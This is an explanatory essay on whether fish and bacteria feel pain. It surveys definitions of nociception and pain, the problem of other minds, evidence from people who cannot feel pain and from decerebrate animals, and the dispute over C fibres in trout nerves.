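# Do fish and bacteria feel anything when they respond to harm?

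## Pain, nociception and the problem of other minds

Living things respond to what damages them. In people the response usually comes with pain, and most people assume the same is true of dogs and horses. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether it is true of fish, and a few authors have raised the question for bacteria and other single-celled organisms. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as which nerves a trout has or how a bacterium steers, and partly about what such facts can establish about feeling, since nobody observes another organism's feelings directly.

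A person touches a hot stove, pulls the hand away and complains that it hurts. Two types of thin nerve fibre, C and Aδ, carry the signal to the spinal cord, where cells pass it to motor neurons, which make the muscles pull the hand back. Other signals travel from the spinal cord to the brain. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, a short explainer from the University of California, San Francisco, pain occurs only when the brain turns those signals into an unpleasant experience. The person's complaint is the evidence that this has happened.

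When an experimenter injects acid into a rainbow trout's lip, nerve cells that respond to damage fire and the trout's behaviour changes, but it cannot tell anyone how it feels, or whether it feels anything. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the debate, Mason and Lavery (2022) write that nobody disputes the existence of these nerve cells, which physiologists have found in trout, goldfish and carp; the dispute is about awareness.

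*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, changes direction more often when proteins in its membrane detect a rising concentration of a repellent chemical. As a result, it tends to end up where there is less of the chemical. It has no nerves and cannot report whether it feels anything.

Trout are teleosts, a large group of bony fishes that also includes goldfish, cod and zebrafish. Most experiments on fish pain have used teleosts, which are vertebrates with a spinal cord and a brain. Bacteria are single cells without a nucleus. Protists, such as *Paramecium* and the trumpet-shaped *Stentor*, are also mostly single-celled, but they have a nucleus and are usually much larger. Neither bacteria nor protists have a nervous system.

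### What the words mean

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field, defines a noxious stimulus in its list of standard terms, *Pain Terms* (2011), as one that damages or threatens to damage normal tissue. It defines a nociceptor as a high-threshold sensory receptor of the nervous system that responds to such stimuli, and nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". According to a note to the nociception entry, a sensation of pain need not follow.

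Under this definition, a bacterium cannot have nociception, because it has no neurons. As a single cell, it has no tissue either, so a toxin is noxious to it only if "noxious" is extended to cover damage to a cell. That extension seems harmless, but calling the bacterium's escape "nociception" is more likely to mislead, because the word implies a nervous system. "Harm-avoidance response" is a safer name for any movement or internal change that reduces an organism's exposure to harm, whether or not nerves produce it.

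Pain, unlike nociception, is an experience. IASP's current definition, adopted in 2020, describes it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles the experience accompanying it. The previous definition, from 1979, ended with "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* how a task force of fourteen spent nearly two years on the replacement. The task force consulted the philosopher Peter Singer, who with two colleagues objected that the 1979 wording confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. The distinction matters for fish because a trout could be in pain with no observer able to tell.

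Two of the six notes to the 2020 definition bear directly on the trout. According to one, "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons," so the discovery of nociceptors in trout does not prove that they feel pain. According to the other, an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal, so trout could feel pain even though they cannot tell us about it.

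The definition does not mention a brain, but pain researchers usually add one. Treede, a neurophysiologist at Heidelberg University, describes pain as a result of network activity in the brain, and contrasts nociception, which an outside observer can study, with pain, which is a first-person experience. The evidence for adding the brain comes largely from patients. Under general anaesthesia, a surgeon's cut can raise the heart rate and blood pressure of a patient who feels nothing, and after a stroke some patients feel pain without any noxious stimulus. These findings about humans do not make "brain" part of the meaning of "pain", and it is an open question whether they apply to organisms built differently.

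In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, the clinicians Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage but allows exceptions, so a patient can truly claim to be in pain even though the doctor finds no damage. Fish and bacteria present the reverse difficulty, because an observer can see the damage but has no report of pain to rely on.

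Two more terms need fixing. Phenomenal consciousness means having any experience at all, so that there is, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be the organism. "Sentience" has two uses. Some authors mean by it phenomenal consciousness in general. Others, Mason and Lavery among them, keep it for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. (The good or bad character of an experience is its valence, a word that cell biologists also use for the attractive or repellent effect of a chemical, with no implication that the cell likes or dislikes it.)

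Using "sentient" in both senses causes confusion, because a creature can have some components of consciousness without others. Some people are born unable to feel pain, yet they see, hear and enjoy things like anyone else. So proof that a fish consciously sees would show that it is sentient in the wide sense but leave open whether an injury hurts it. Pain requires sentience in the narrow sense, and someone who calls a bacterium "sentient" may or may not mean it in that sense.

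### Explaining a response and explaining a feeling

Even if biologists worked out every step between the acid and the trout's behaviour, they might still not know whether the trout is in pain. The best-known reason for doubt comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" one. The easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates between stimuli and reacts to them, brings information together, and reports its own states. These are all functions, and we explain a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it. Solving the easy problems may still take a century or two of work. The hard problem is to explain why performing any of these functions comes with experience.

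Chalmers compares explaining experience with explaining genes. A gene is something that stores and transmits hereditary information, so once biologists had shown how DNA does this, anyone who still asked why it is a gene would have misunderstood the word. He holds that the same is true of life and learning. But someone who knows how a system detects damage and reacts to it can still ask, without making that mistake, why this feels like anything.

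Everything an experimenter can record in the trout or the bacterium, such as the firing of a nerve, a change in swimming, or even learning to avoid a place, belongs to what Chalmers calls the easy problems. A full account of the bacterium's steering would therefore not mention feeling. This does not show that the bacterium feels nothing, because on Chalmers's view a full functional account of the person at the stove would not mention feeling either, and that person does feel. The microbiologist Norris (2021) proposes in *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* that bacteria have qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The hard problem leaves room for this proposal but provides no evidence for it.

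Not everyone accepts that there is a hard problem. Chalmers counts Daniel Dennett among the philosophers who deny that anything remains to explain once the functions are explained. For them, the question about the trout is an ordinary scientific one about which functions its nervous system performs and whether those functions make up pain. Even if Chalmers is right that explaining a function doesn't explain experience, the function could still be good evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* illustrates a closely related distinction with fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, but fever is still evidence of influenza. It is hard to find out which functions are good evidence of experience, because people can check them only against their own experiences.

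### Two ways of inferring feeling in others

The problem of other minds arises first among human beings. I know that I am in pain without inferring it, but I know that you are only from what you do and say. No instrument would remove this difference. Even telepathy would not, as the philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out, because any experience I came to have would be mine and not yours. Philosophers have relied mainly on two kinds of inference to justify the belief that others have minds.

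The older one is the argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* gives John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century version: other people have bodies like mine, and they show the outward signs that in my own case feelings cause, so they have feelings too. Schukraft, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out its general form:

1. I have certain properties (a body of a certain kind, a tendency to cry out when cut).
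2. The other has the same properties.
3. I have a further property, pain.
4. So the other probably has pain as well.

The standard objection to inferring other minds from one's own is that it generalises from a sample of one. I would be foolish to conclude that everybody owns a purple bow tie because I do, an example from Sober's *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), but it is sensible to conclude from my own navel that other people have navels. Sober's explanation is that my own case supports a conclusion about others only when combined with background assumptions, which the theory of evolution can supply for other species.

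He argues by counting evolutionary changes. Suppose humans and another species share a behaviour that a mental state, M, produces in humans, but that another internal mechanism, A, could also produce. If both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, M needs to have arisen only once to explain it in both, whereas M in humans and A in the other species would require at least two changes. The simpler history therefore favours M in both. This advantage disappears if the behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages, because both hypotheses then require two changes. It can also disappear if the physical states behind the behaviour differ between the species.

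People and trout are both vertebrates, and it is plausible that they inherited nociceptors and the habit of recoiling from injury from a shared ancestor. This gives some support to the hypothesis that they share pain too. However, a trout's forebrain lacks the layered cortex of a mammal's, and one of the main questions in the debate is whether this kind of physical difference cancels that support. Shared ancestry gives hardly any such support for *E. coli*, which swims by rotating long filaments. A person's reflex of pulling a hand back from a stove is not an inherited version of that movement. Evolutionary simplicity therefore gives no reason to think either that the bacterium feels something or that it doesn't.

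The other argument for other minds is an inference to the best explanation. People cry out when cut and nurse the wound afterwards, and pain explains this better than the hypothesis that they are robots following a program. The philosopher Robert Pargetter compared the belief in other minds to the belief in electrons, which nobody observes either. A claimed advantage of this inference is that it does not require the other creature to resemble me, so it can be applied to other species. Michael Tye, who applies it to simple animals, relies on what he calls Newton's rule, which is roughly that the same effects should be assigned the same causes. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a rule of thumb, so it has exceptions, which Schukraft calls defeaters. For example, if I opened my neighbours' heads and found a crude radio receiver in each, I would have to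 give up pain as the explanation of their cries.

If Mckilliam is right in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, the inference from behaviour to pain becomes much weaker as organisms become less like us. When I infer from a wet street that it rained, the rain explains the wetness. He argues that feeling does not explain behaviour in this way. An intelligent being with no experiences of its own could explain all human behaviour by beliefs, plans and brain processes, and would have no reason to add that some of these feel like something. We add it because we know it from our own case. Inferring another's pain is then more like tasting one chilli and expecting the others on the bush to be hot, because it depends on a common mechanism that makes the cases alike. On this view, the argument that pain is the best explanation of behaviour also relies on analogy, and where the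 mechanism is profoundly different, similar behaviour is not evidence of experience.

This would count against any attempt to infer feeling from the bacterium's escape. It would count less clearly against inferring feeling in the trout, because Mckilliam does not hold that similar mechanisms must be made of similar material. He thinks the mechanisms that matter are cognitive, and a fish might carry out the relevant processing with different anatomy.

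A lack of pain behaviour is also weaker evidence against feeling in organisms more distant from us. Schukraft observes that an insect's hard outer skeleton prevents it from grimacing, so the lack of a grimace hardly counts against insect pain. No sign of pain is universal. A bacterium could not limp or nurse a wound even if it felt pain, so its failure to do so is not evidence that it feels nothing.

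### Why "no brain, no pain" does not follow

A working human brain, in the right state, is sufficient for pain, but that does not make it necessary. Rain is enough to wet a street, and so is a burst pipe. Many people commit a fallacy when they conclude from the human case that an organism without a brain, or without the parts of the brain that matter in humans, cannot feel pain.

The better argument starts with humans. If damage to some part of the brain abolishes a person's pain, then people need that part to feel pain. But other species may use something else or need no equivalent. People need lungs to get oxygen, for example, while trout use gills and *E. coli* absorbs it through its surface without any special organ. The comparison has a limit, as Chalmers's distinction would predict, because taking up oxygen is a function that a chemist can measure in the trout and the bacterium, and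 there is no such measurement for pain.

Mason and Lavery point out that even if scientists knew that some property of nervous systems was sufficient for consciousness, they would still not know whether a system with 95 or 80 per cent of that property was conscious. This problem applies to fish, whose nervous systems have many, but not all, of the features of human ones.

None of this is evidence that bacteria feel anything. Inferring that a pebble feels nothing because it has no brain is the same fallacy, although the conclusion is true. There is also a reason for doubt that avoids the fallacy. Every organism that has reported pain has had a brain, and interfering with the brain alters or removes the pain. It is therefore reasonable to look for a brain, though how much confidence this deserves depends on how far one trusts a generalisation from humans alone. Mason and Lavery themselves assume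 that experience requires a nervous system, and they present this as the conventional view, on which there is no consensus. The American psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn, who wrote *The Animal Mind* (1908), was more open to the possibility of simpler minds. She held that nobody can prove the simplest living things lack consciousness, and she discussed what an amoeba's experiences might be like if it has any.

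## Responses to harm without reported feeling in people and operated animals

Only people can tell a researcher whether something hurt. If a person can respond to harm in a certain way and feel nothing, the same response in a trout does not prove that the trout feels something. People's reports are imperfect, because people forget what they felt and some brain injuries leave patients unable to describe it, but researchers have no better way to check whether other signs indicate feeling.

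### People who cannot feel pain

Doctors in northern Pakistan knew of a ten-year-old boy who felt no pain and performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in the same region, aged four to fourteen, who had never felt pain anywhere in the body. As infants they had bitten their own lips and tongues, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. An examiner squeezed their Achilles tendons, pressed a thumbnail hard into their fingertips and drew blood. The children felt all of this but called none of it painful or unpleasant. Touch, warmth, cold, tickling and pressure felt normal to them.

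All six had inherited two broken copies of SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7. This channel is a pore that helps nerve cells fire by letting sodium ions in, and nociceptors have many of them. To check that the mutations disabled the channel, the researchers put normal and mutated versions of the gene into cultured human cells and measured the current that flowed. Adjusted for cell size, the current was about 373 units with the normal gene, 5 or 6 with the mutated ones, and 3 in cells with no copy.

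Most of the children in the case histories had suffered broken bones or bone infections, which were painless and were noticed only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. Researchers list limping and guarding an injury as signs of pain in animals, but these children did both without pain, perhaps because a broken leg works badly. The older children had also learned when other people expect pain, and acted hurt after football tackles.

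Mice without the channel Nav1.7 in their sensory neurons are much less sensitive to heat and pressure than normal mice, but their nociceptors still respond. *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* (MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which the researchers deleted the channel and watched the neurons through a microscope while the mice were under anaesthesia. Of all the neurons that reacted to any stimulus, 45 per cent reacted to heat in normal mice, and 48 and 34 per cent did in two altered strains. The share reacting to a pinch fell from 40 per cent to 22 and 27. The signal weakened in the spinal cord, where it took about three times as much electric current to make the neurons release their chemical messenger. Naloxone, which blocks the body's opioid receptors, restored the release almost to normal and reversed 71 per cent of the mice's insensitivity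 to heat. It also made two of three people without the channel more sensitive to heat.

This may not be the full explanation in people, because nerve recordings from three patients without Nav1.7 showed no sign of working C fibres. But the mouse results make it hard to treat a firing nociceptor as a sign of pain, since the damage signal can leave the skin normally and still have little effect on the animal.

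One of the men MacDonald and colleagues tested had taught himself as a teenager to avoid injury by attending to a tingling feeling. Above 42°C the tingling grew stronger as the temperature rose, but he never found it unpleasant. He therefore protects himself using a graded signal of harm that does not hurt. A fish that keeps away from hot water, and keeps further away from hotter water, could in principle be doing the same, although the man does feel the tingling.

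In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding uses people like these in an argument about bacteria. Vinding argues that their brains are full of living cells, electrochemical signals and information processing, yet they do not suffer, so none of those things can be enough for suffering. An obvious objection is that some part of such a person might suffer without the person having access to it. Vinding answers that the processes the person does have access to also consist of living cells, and they are free of pain. This seems to count against the idea that life as such brings suffering. It is weaker against the view that each cell has feelings of its own, because someone who holds that view would not expect the person to know about them.

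### Pain that patients do not mind, and pain without injury

Some patients with brain damage seem to show the opposite pattern, in which they recognise pain but do not respond. Schilder and Stengel described this in 1928 and named it pain asymbolia. In the best-known series, *Asymbolia for pain* (1988), Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda examined six people after a stroke or a haemorrhage. The doctors pricked and pinched them, applied painful heat, bent their joints too far and threatened them with slaps and needles. The patients hardly flinched, and some laughed. The doctors also tested three of them with an electric current. On average these patients first called it painful at 5.1 milliamperes, against 3.9 for five healthy people, but the range between the current they first found painful and the current they could not bear was more than 600 per cent greater than in the healthy people.

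The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that patients with pain asymbolia have "pain without painfulness". If that is right, pain has at least two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness, and an animal could have the first without the second. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, reexamined the case reports and found them much less clear. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that a prick hurt, but only after the doctor asked whether it did, and she added that she did not know what it really was and that maybe her heart hurt. In another series, two patients repeatedly denied that a pin hurt even when it drew blood. Many of the patients in these reports also had trouble understanding or producing speech.

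Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some asymbolic patients have no language disorder and do call what they feel pain, and that people whose pain has changed would be expected to describe it confusedly. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein thinks that these patients feel pain but have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which would explain why they ignore threats as well as pinpricks. The anatomy is also uncertain. All six of Berthier's patients had damage in or near the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that nobody has replicated this finding, and that a patient who had lost most of the insula on both sides still minded pain.

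Under the IASP definition, an experience that is not unpleasant is not pain, but for the question about fish, what the patients did matters more than what their experience is called. According to Berthier and colleagues, they seemed unable to learn to escape or protect themselves. This suggests that unpleasantness helps people learn to avoid harm. If so, a fish's learning to avoid harm would be a reason to suspect that it feels something unpleasant. The evidence is weak, because the damage may have destroyed the patients' ability to learn as well as the unpleasantness, and the man with the tingling learned to protect himself without any unpleasantness.

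Pain also occurs when nothing is damaging the body. In the thermal grill illusion, many people feel a burning pain when alternating cool and warm bars touch their skin, though none of the bars is at a harmful temperature. According to a review of fifteen studies cited in *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions and implications for treatment*, between 76 and 87 per cent of amputees have pain in the missing limb at some time.

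### Responses to stimuli that people do not notice

People can also respond to a stimulus that they say they did not experience. In blindsight, people left blind in part of their field of view by damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing there, yet they avoid obstacles in that area. When a researcher makes them guess, they do better than chance at saying which of two objects is larger, which way something is moving, or what emotion a face expresses. In numbsense, the equivalent for touch, a patient who has lost all feeling in part of the body can still correctly indicate where somebody touched it, while believing the answer is a guess.

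People with normal senses also respond to pictures they don't notice, which researchers flash and quickly cover with another picture. Mason and Lavery's *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* collects many such experiments. Frightening pictures that people do not notice make them jump more at a sudden noise. If a hidden picture regularly comes before an electric shock, people begin to react to the picture, and so did a blind patient whose visual cortex no longer worked. People formerly addicted to opioids pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they felt nothing.

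Sleeping people can also learn that one stimulus predicts another, and so can mammals under anaesthetics that make people unconscious. Rats that tasted a flavour and then became ill under anaesthesia later avoided that flavour.

These results are open to doubt. In at least one of the experiments with hidden pictures, people were partly aware of the pictures, and other laboratories have not always obtained the same results. People who report nothing after sleep or anaesthesia may have felt something and forgotten it. Still, the methods differ greatly, so it would be surprising if they all erred in the same direction.

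### Animals with the brain disconnected or partly removed

Experimenters have performed operations on animals that no one could perform on people. A spinal animal has had its spinal cord cut, so its hind legs have no connection with the brain. A decerebrate animal has lost the cerebral cortex and most of the structures beneath it, including the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. A decorticate animal has lost only the cortex.

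Spinal rats, whose spinal cords have been cut off from the brain, still pull a leg back from a noxious stimulus, and they can also learn. When a foot receives shocks, a spinal rat learns to hold the leg up to avoid them, and it then learns faster with the other leg. The brain can play no part in this learning. In people, damage to nerves outside the brain does not impair consciousness in general, so most researchers assume that the cord learns without anything feeling the shocks.

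In 1977, Norman, Buchwald and Villablanca trained cats that had neither forebrain nor midbrain, using two tones, only one of which signalled a shock. The cats slowly learned to blink at that tone, and when the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new arrangement too. In other laboratories, decerebrate rats learned to suppress their natural tendency to turn uphill on a slope when turning uphill brought a shock to the tail, and pigeons without a forebrain learned to peck at a disc for food only when a light showed that food was available.

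The decerebrate rats that Clifford Woolf described in 1984 look the most like animals in pain. When he applied a noxious stimulus, they pulled away, cried out, turned to the injured place, licked or bit it, and tried to escape or attack. When the stimulus stopped, they went back to sitting still or grooming. Intact rats would have gone on licking the wound, kept still and avoided the experimenter. An observer would probably have thought the decerebrate rats were suffering during the first few seconds, but might have doubted it after a few minutes.

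### Mason and Lavery's argument

Mason and Lavery group severed spinal cords, plants and protozoa, unaware people and decerebrate animals together as S.P.U.D., after the initials. They assume that none of these experiences the stimulus. If that is so, no response that a S.P.U.D. case can make requires sentience, and a sceptic can reasonably remain unconvinced by the same response in a fish. The table lists the responses that Mason and Lavery report.

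| Response | Severed spinal cord | Plants and protozoa | Unaware people | Decerebrate mammals and birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away from harm or obstacles | Rats, cats and people withdraw a limb | *Paramecium* jerks back from a shock | Blindsight patients avoid obstacles | Rats withdraw and try to escape |
| Reactions that look emotional | None reported | None reported | Imitating the expression on an unseen face | Rats cry out and lick wounds; chicks give distress calls when cold |
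| Response changes with drugs, hunger or mood | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal | A local anaesthetic dulls the leaf-closing of mimosa | Unnoticed frightening pictures increase startle | Hungry rats take in more sugar; morphine weakens tail withdrawal |
| Telling stimuli apart | None reported | Mimosa distinguishes a touch from a water drop | Guessing correctly above chance | Cats tell two tones apart |
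| Learning that a signal predicts an event | Yes, with shock | Reported in *Paramecium*; disputed in plants | Yes, including during sleep | Cats, rabbits and guinea pigs |
| Improving an existing movement to gain or avoid something | Rats hold up a leg | Not in plants | Disputed | Rats and pigeons |
| Learning an arbitrary action from scratch | No evidence | No evidence | Disputed | Doubtful |

Some authors reply that a fish may show many of these signs together, and that many signs should be more convincing than one. Mason and Lavery answer that signs which fit an unfeeling animal as well as a feeling one are weak evidence of feeling, however many there are.

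Whether this is correct depends on the words "as well as". A response that can occur without feeling may still be evidence of feeling, as fever is of influenza. Probability theory gives an exact way to put this:

odds of feeling after seeing the response = odds before × (chance of the response if the animal feels ÷ chance of the response if it does not)

The S.P.U.D. cases show that the probability of responding to harm without feeling is above zero. The response would be worthless as evidence of feeling only if it were equally likely with and without feeling. Suppose, hypothetically, that nine in ten feeling species nurse a wound and three in ten unfeeling species do. Then seeing a fish nurse a wound would triple the odds that it feels. Three such signs would multiply the odds by twenty-seven if they were independent, but they seldom are. A single nociceptive pathway could produce the licking,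 the withdrawal and the learning, in which case they shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence.

Trout and rats inherited a spinal cord and hindbrain from a common ancestor. If these parts can produce withdrawal and simple learning by themselves in a rat, they probably can in a trout, so a trout that felt nothing would probably still respond in these ways. Avoiding a noxious stimulus, or learning that a light predicts a shock, is therefore only weak evidence that a trout feels anything.

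Mason and Lavery's argument is weakest on painkillers. They hold that a drug reducing a fish's reaction to injury cannot show that the fish feels pain, because morphine reduces tail withdrawal in spinal and decerebrate rats. But one of the two studies they cite for this, by Matthies and Franklin (1992), is titled *Formalin pain is expressed in decerebrate rats but not attenuated by morphine*. Formalin is an irritant, and injecting it under the skin causes a prolonged reaction, unlike the quick flick of a tail. Experimenters who inject acid into a trout's lip also study a prolonged reaction. If morphine needs the forebrain to calm that sort of reaction in a rat, its effect in fish may be better evidence of pain than it appears in the table, although the drug could still act in the forebrain without changing any feeling.

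### What seems to be missing

Several abilities disappear along with awareness, or at least nobody has convincingly found them without it. The clearest results are for actions made after a delay. A blindsight patient reaching for an object opens finger and thumb to about the right width, but not if made to wait two seconds after the object is presented. The same delay abolishes the ability to reach around an unseen obstacle, and patients with numbsense also lose their accuracy after a delay. Apparently these patients can use information as it arrives but cannot retain it.

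People and animals may be unable to learn a new, arbitrary action without feeling. A spinal rat that holds up its leg is adjusting a movement that the shock already causes, whereas full operant learning includes actions such as pressing a lever, which rats do not naturally do when hungry. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, but decorticate rats, which still had a thalamus, succeeded. Some experimenters reported that hidden cues could teach people when to press a button for money. Others could not repeat this, and the volunteers already knew that their task was to press the button. The Grau group, which did much of the work on spinal rats, found no evidence that a spinal cord can learn in this fuller way. However, few people have tried to teach arbitrary actions to spinal or decerebrate animals, which do not move much on their own, so the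 lack of evidence may be due to a lack of experiments.

People who are unaware of a stimulus also say that they are guessing about it, and they are reluctant to bet on their answers even when the answers are right. In the tasks that Mason and Lavery review, they are right at most 60 or 70 per cent of the time. An animal that could report its own state correctly nine times out of ten, and decline to answer when unsure, would be doing something that no unaware person has done. Mason and Lavery use these findings to propose several new tests for fish.

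Most of the evidence about delay and confidence comes from studies of vision and touch, so it may show what conscious perception adds but not what the unpleasantness of pain adds.

### How safe the assumptions are

Much of the argument assumes that the S.P.U.D. cases feel nothing, as Mason and Lavery acknowledge. Other scientists have challenged this assumption most directly for decerebrate animals. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support consciousness by itself. His evidence included children born with almost no cortex, who nevertheless smile, laugh and show preferences. Laboratory guidelines are also cautious, requiring anaesthesia for surgery on decorticate mammals, which keep the thalamus, but not on decerebrate ones.

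If Merker is right, whether a decerebrate animal can feel pain depends largely on where the surgeon cut. Some decerebrate animals keep the superior colliculi, a part of the midbrain that is important in Merker's theory, and some lose them. Woolf's rats might then have had brief pain that ended with the stimulus. That is much harder to argue for the spinal rats, or for the cats that learned to tell two tones apart, since those cats had no midbrain. The most lifelike reactions in the table are therefore the least certain to have happened without feeling, while withdrawal and simple learning would still count as responses without feeling even if Merker is right.

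Relying on report creates a different problem. Mason and Lavery allow that an experience might occur without its owner being able to use or report it. If so, a blindsight patient's denial shows only that the patient has no reportable sight, and some unreported experience could remain. In the extreme case of a severed spinal cord, the patient can truthfully say that they feel nothing from their legs, and would say so whether or not the cord below the injury produced any feeling. Few researchers believe that it does, but nobody has a way of checking. Anyone who took unreported experience seriously would have to give up both report as a test for feeling and the conclusion that these responses occur without feeling.

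What people with blindsight can do without awareness may be a poor guide to what a wholly unconscious animal could do, because these people are conscious in most respects and have brains that normally handle sight consciously.

The paper includes protozoa in the group because it takes experience to require a nervous system, so citing their place in the table as evidence that *Paramecium* feels nothing would be circular. Removing them hardly weakens the argument about fish, since spinal, decerebrate or human cases cover every response in the table. If a rat's spinal cord can avoid harm and learn from it without feeling, then avoidance and simple learning are poor evidence of feeling in a bacterium or a protist. That is a reason not to infer feeling from what cells do, but it isn't evidence that they feel nothing.

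## Fish nerves and brains, and whether pain needs a cortex

Rats without a forebrain still pull away from harm and lick their wounds, so a trout that reacts similarly might be using only its lower brain. Biologists have therefore traced the nerve pathways involved. In mammals, a damage signal travels from the spinal cord, or from the brainstem if it starts in the face, through the thalamus to the cerebral cortex. Trout have counterparts of most of these stages but no layered cortex, and much of the debate about fish pain is over whether pain requires one.

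### Nociceptors in the skin of a trout

Microscopists had found bare nerve endings in fish skin by 1971 but did not know what they responded to. Sneddon (2002), in *Anatomical and Electrophysiological Analysis of the Trigeminal Nerve in a Teleost Fish*, looked for an answer in the rainbow trout's trigeminal nerve, which serves the face. Physiologists sort sensory fibres by thickness. The thick Aα and Aβ fibres mostly carry touch and body position, while the nociceptors are among the thin Aδ fibres and the still thinner C fibres. Unlike C fibres, Aδ fibres have a fatty coat, myelin, that speeds up the signal.

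Sneddon dissected the nerve from three trout, cut it into thin sections and counted the fibres under a light microscope. About 53 per cent were Aβ, 33 per cent Aδ, 9 per cent Aα and 4 per cent C. She then anaesthetised six more trout and recorded impulses from the nerve's cell bodies while she pressed the face with calibrated hairs, heated it or applied weak acetic acid. Some cells responded to pressure and also to the acid or to heat of 50°C. Physiologists call such receptors polymodal, and many nociceptors in mammals and birds are polymodal.

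A year later Sneddon and two colleagues recorded from 58 receptors on the trout's head. Twenty-two responded to both pressure and heat above 40°C, and 18 of those also responded to acetic acid. Some receptors in trout skin fired at a force of 0.001 grams, whereas comparable human receptors need at least 0.6 grams, perhaps because fish skin is easier to damage.

Trout nociceptors are sensitive, but they largely fit the IASP definition, which reserves the word "nociceptor" for receptors with a high threshold. In *Nociception in fish*, Ashley, Sneddon and McCrohan (2007) recorded from 121 receptors in 39 trout and classed 17 as polymodal nociceptors and 22 as nociceptors for pressure and heat. The polymodal ones needed more pressure to fire than the ordinary touch receptors did. In a study of the cornea, the same team (2006) found 13 nociceptors among 27 receptors. *Current Methods to Investigate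 Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish* describes the main damage-sensing channels in zebrafish nociceptors, Trpv1 and Trpa1, as relatives of human ones.

Trout nociceptors differ from those of mammals. Ashley and colleagues tested 120 trout receptors between 4°C and −7°C, and none reacted to cold. They also tried to make receptors more sensitive with heat or chemicals, but each receptor either returned to normal or was permanently damaged. Mammalian nociceptors become more sensitive after an injury, which is partly why a warm shower hurts sunburnt skin. If trout nociceptors do not, a trout's injury may not become tender the way a human's does, unless the spinal cord or brain produces the same effect.

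### The dispute over slow fibres

A hammer blow to the thumb hurts in two waves. Aδ fibres carry a sharp sting that is easy to locate and soon fades. Slower C fibres then carry a spreading ache that is much harder to bear, and blocking the C fibres removes the ache. *Can fish really feel pain?* (Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2014) uses this difference to argue that fish lack the worse kind of pain.

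C fibres make up 83 per cent of the human sural nerve, which serves the skin of the calf and foot, and 82 per cent of the skin branch of the same nerve in rats. They make up about 4 per cent of the trout's trigeminal nerve and about 5 per cent of the tail nerves of carp. Rose and colleagues compare fish with people who have a rare inherited insensitivity to pain and cannot sweat. In these people, C fibres still make up 24 to 28 per cent of the sensory fibres, and the number of Aδ fibres is normal. The researchers ask, if 24 to 28 per cent is too few for a person to feel pain, what use a fish could make of 4 per cent. They argue that Aδ fibres trigger quick escapes in fish, and that fish have no counterpart to slow, agonising pain.

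Fish have a smaller share of C fibres than mammals, but the gap is smaller than the figures for skin nerves suggest. Sneddon cites counts from the trigeminal root itself, where C fibres make up about 50 per cent of the fibres in cats and people and 65 per cent in frogs. Those counts came from an electron microscope. Sneddon used a light microscope on the trout and thought electron microscopy unnecessary because she saw so few C fibres. She may have missed some, because the trout's C fibres measured between 0.1 and 1.2 micrometres across and a light microscope cannot separate objects much less than 0.2 micrometres apart. But she would have had to miss more than nine in ten for the trout to match a cat's share.

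The comparison with people who cannot feel pain is the weakest part of the argument. Their condition comes from a faulty gene for a receptor that developing nociceptors need to survive, so their remaining C fibres are probably mostly of other kinds. Rose and colleagues point out that nociceptors cannot be distinguished from other thin fibres under a microscope. A trout with 4 per cent C fibres might therefore have more working nociceptors than a person with 24 per cent.

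Some evidence also suggests that Aδ fibres in trout have the role that C fibres have in people. Sneddon classed impulses longer than 2 milliseconds as belonging to C fibres. The two polymodal receptors whose recordings she printed, one responding to acid and the other to heat, produced impulses of 1.9 and 2.0 milliseconds, at the slow end of the range she gave for Aβ and Aδ fibres. In people, about 90 per cent of C-fibre nociceptors are polymodal. If trout detect acid and heat mainly through Aδ fibres instead, their small share of C fibres is only weak evidence of how much the acid bothers them.

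Sneddon thinks that fish need fewer C fibres because water buffers heat, dilutes chemicals and supports the body, whereas land animals face sudden changes of temperature, noxious gases and falls. This is plausible, but it suggests that fish feel a narrower range of pains than mammals, or milder ones, rather than none. Rose and colleagues themselves count the brief sting that Aδ fibres produce in people as pain, so fibre counts alone could show at most that fish don't feel the ache. To show that trout don't feel the sting either, Rose and colleagues need an argument about the brain.

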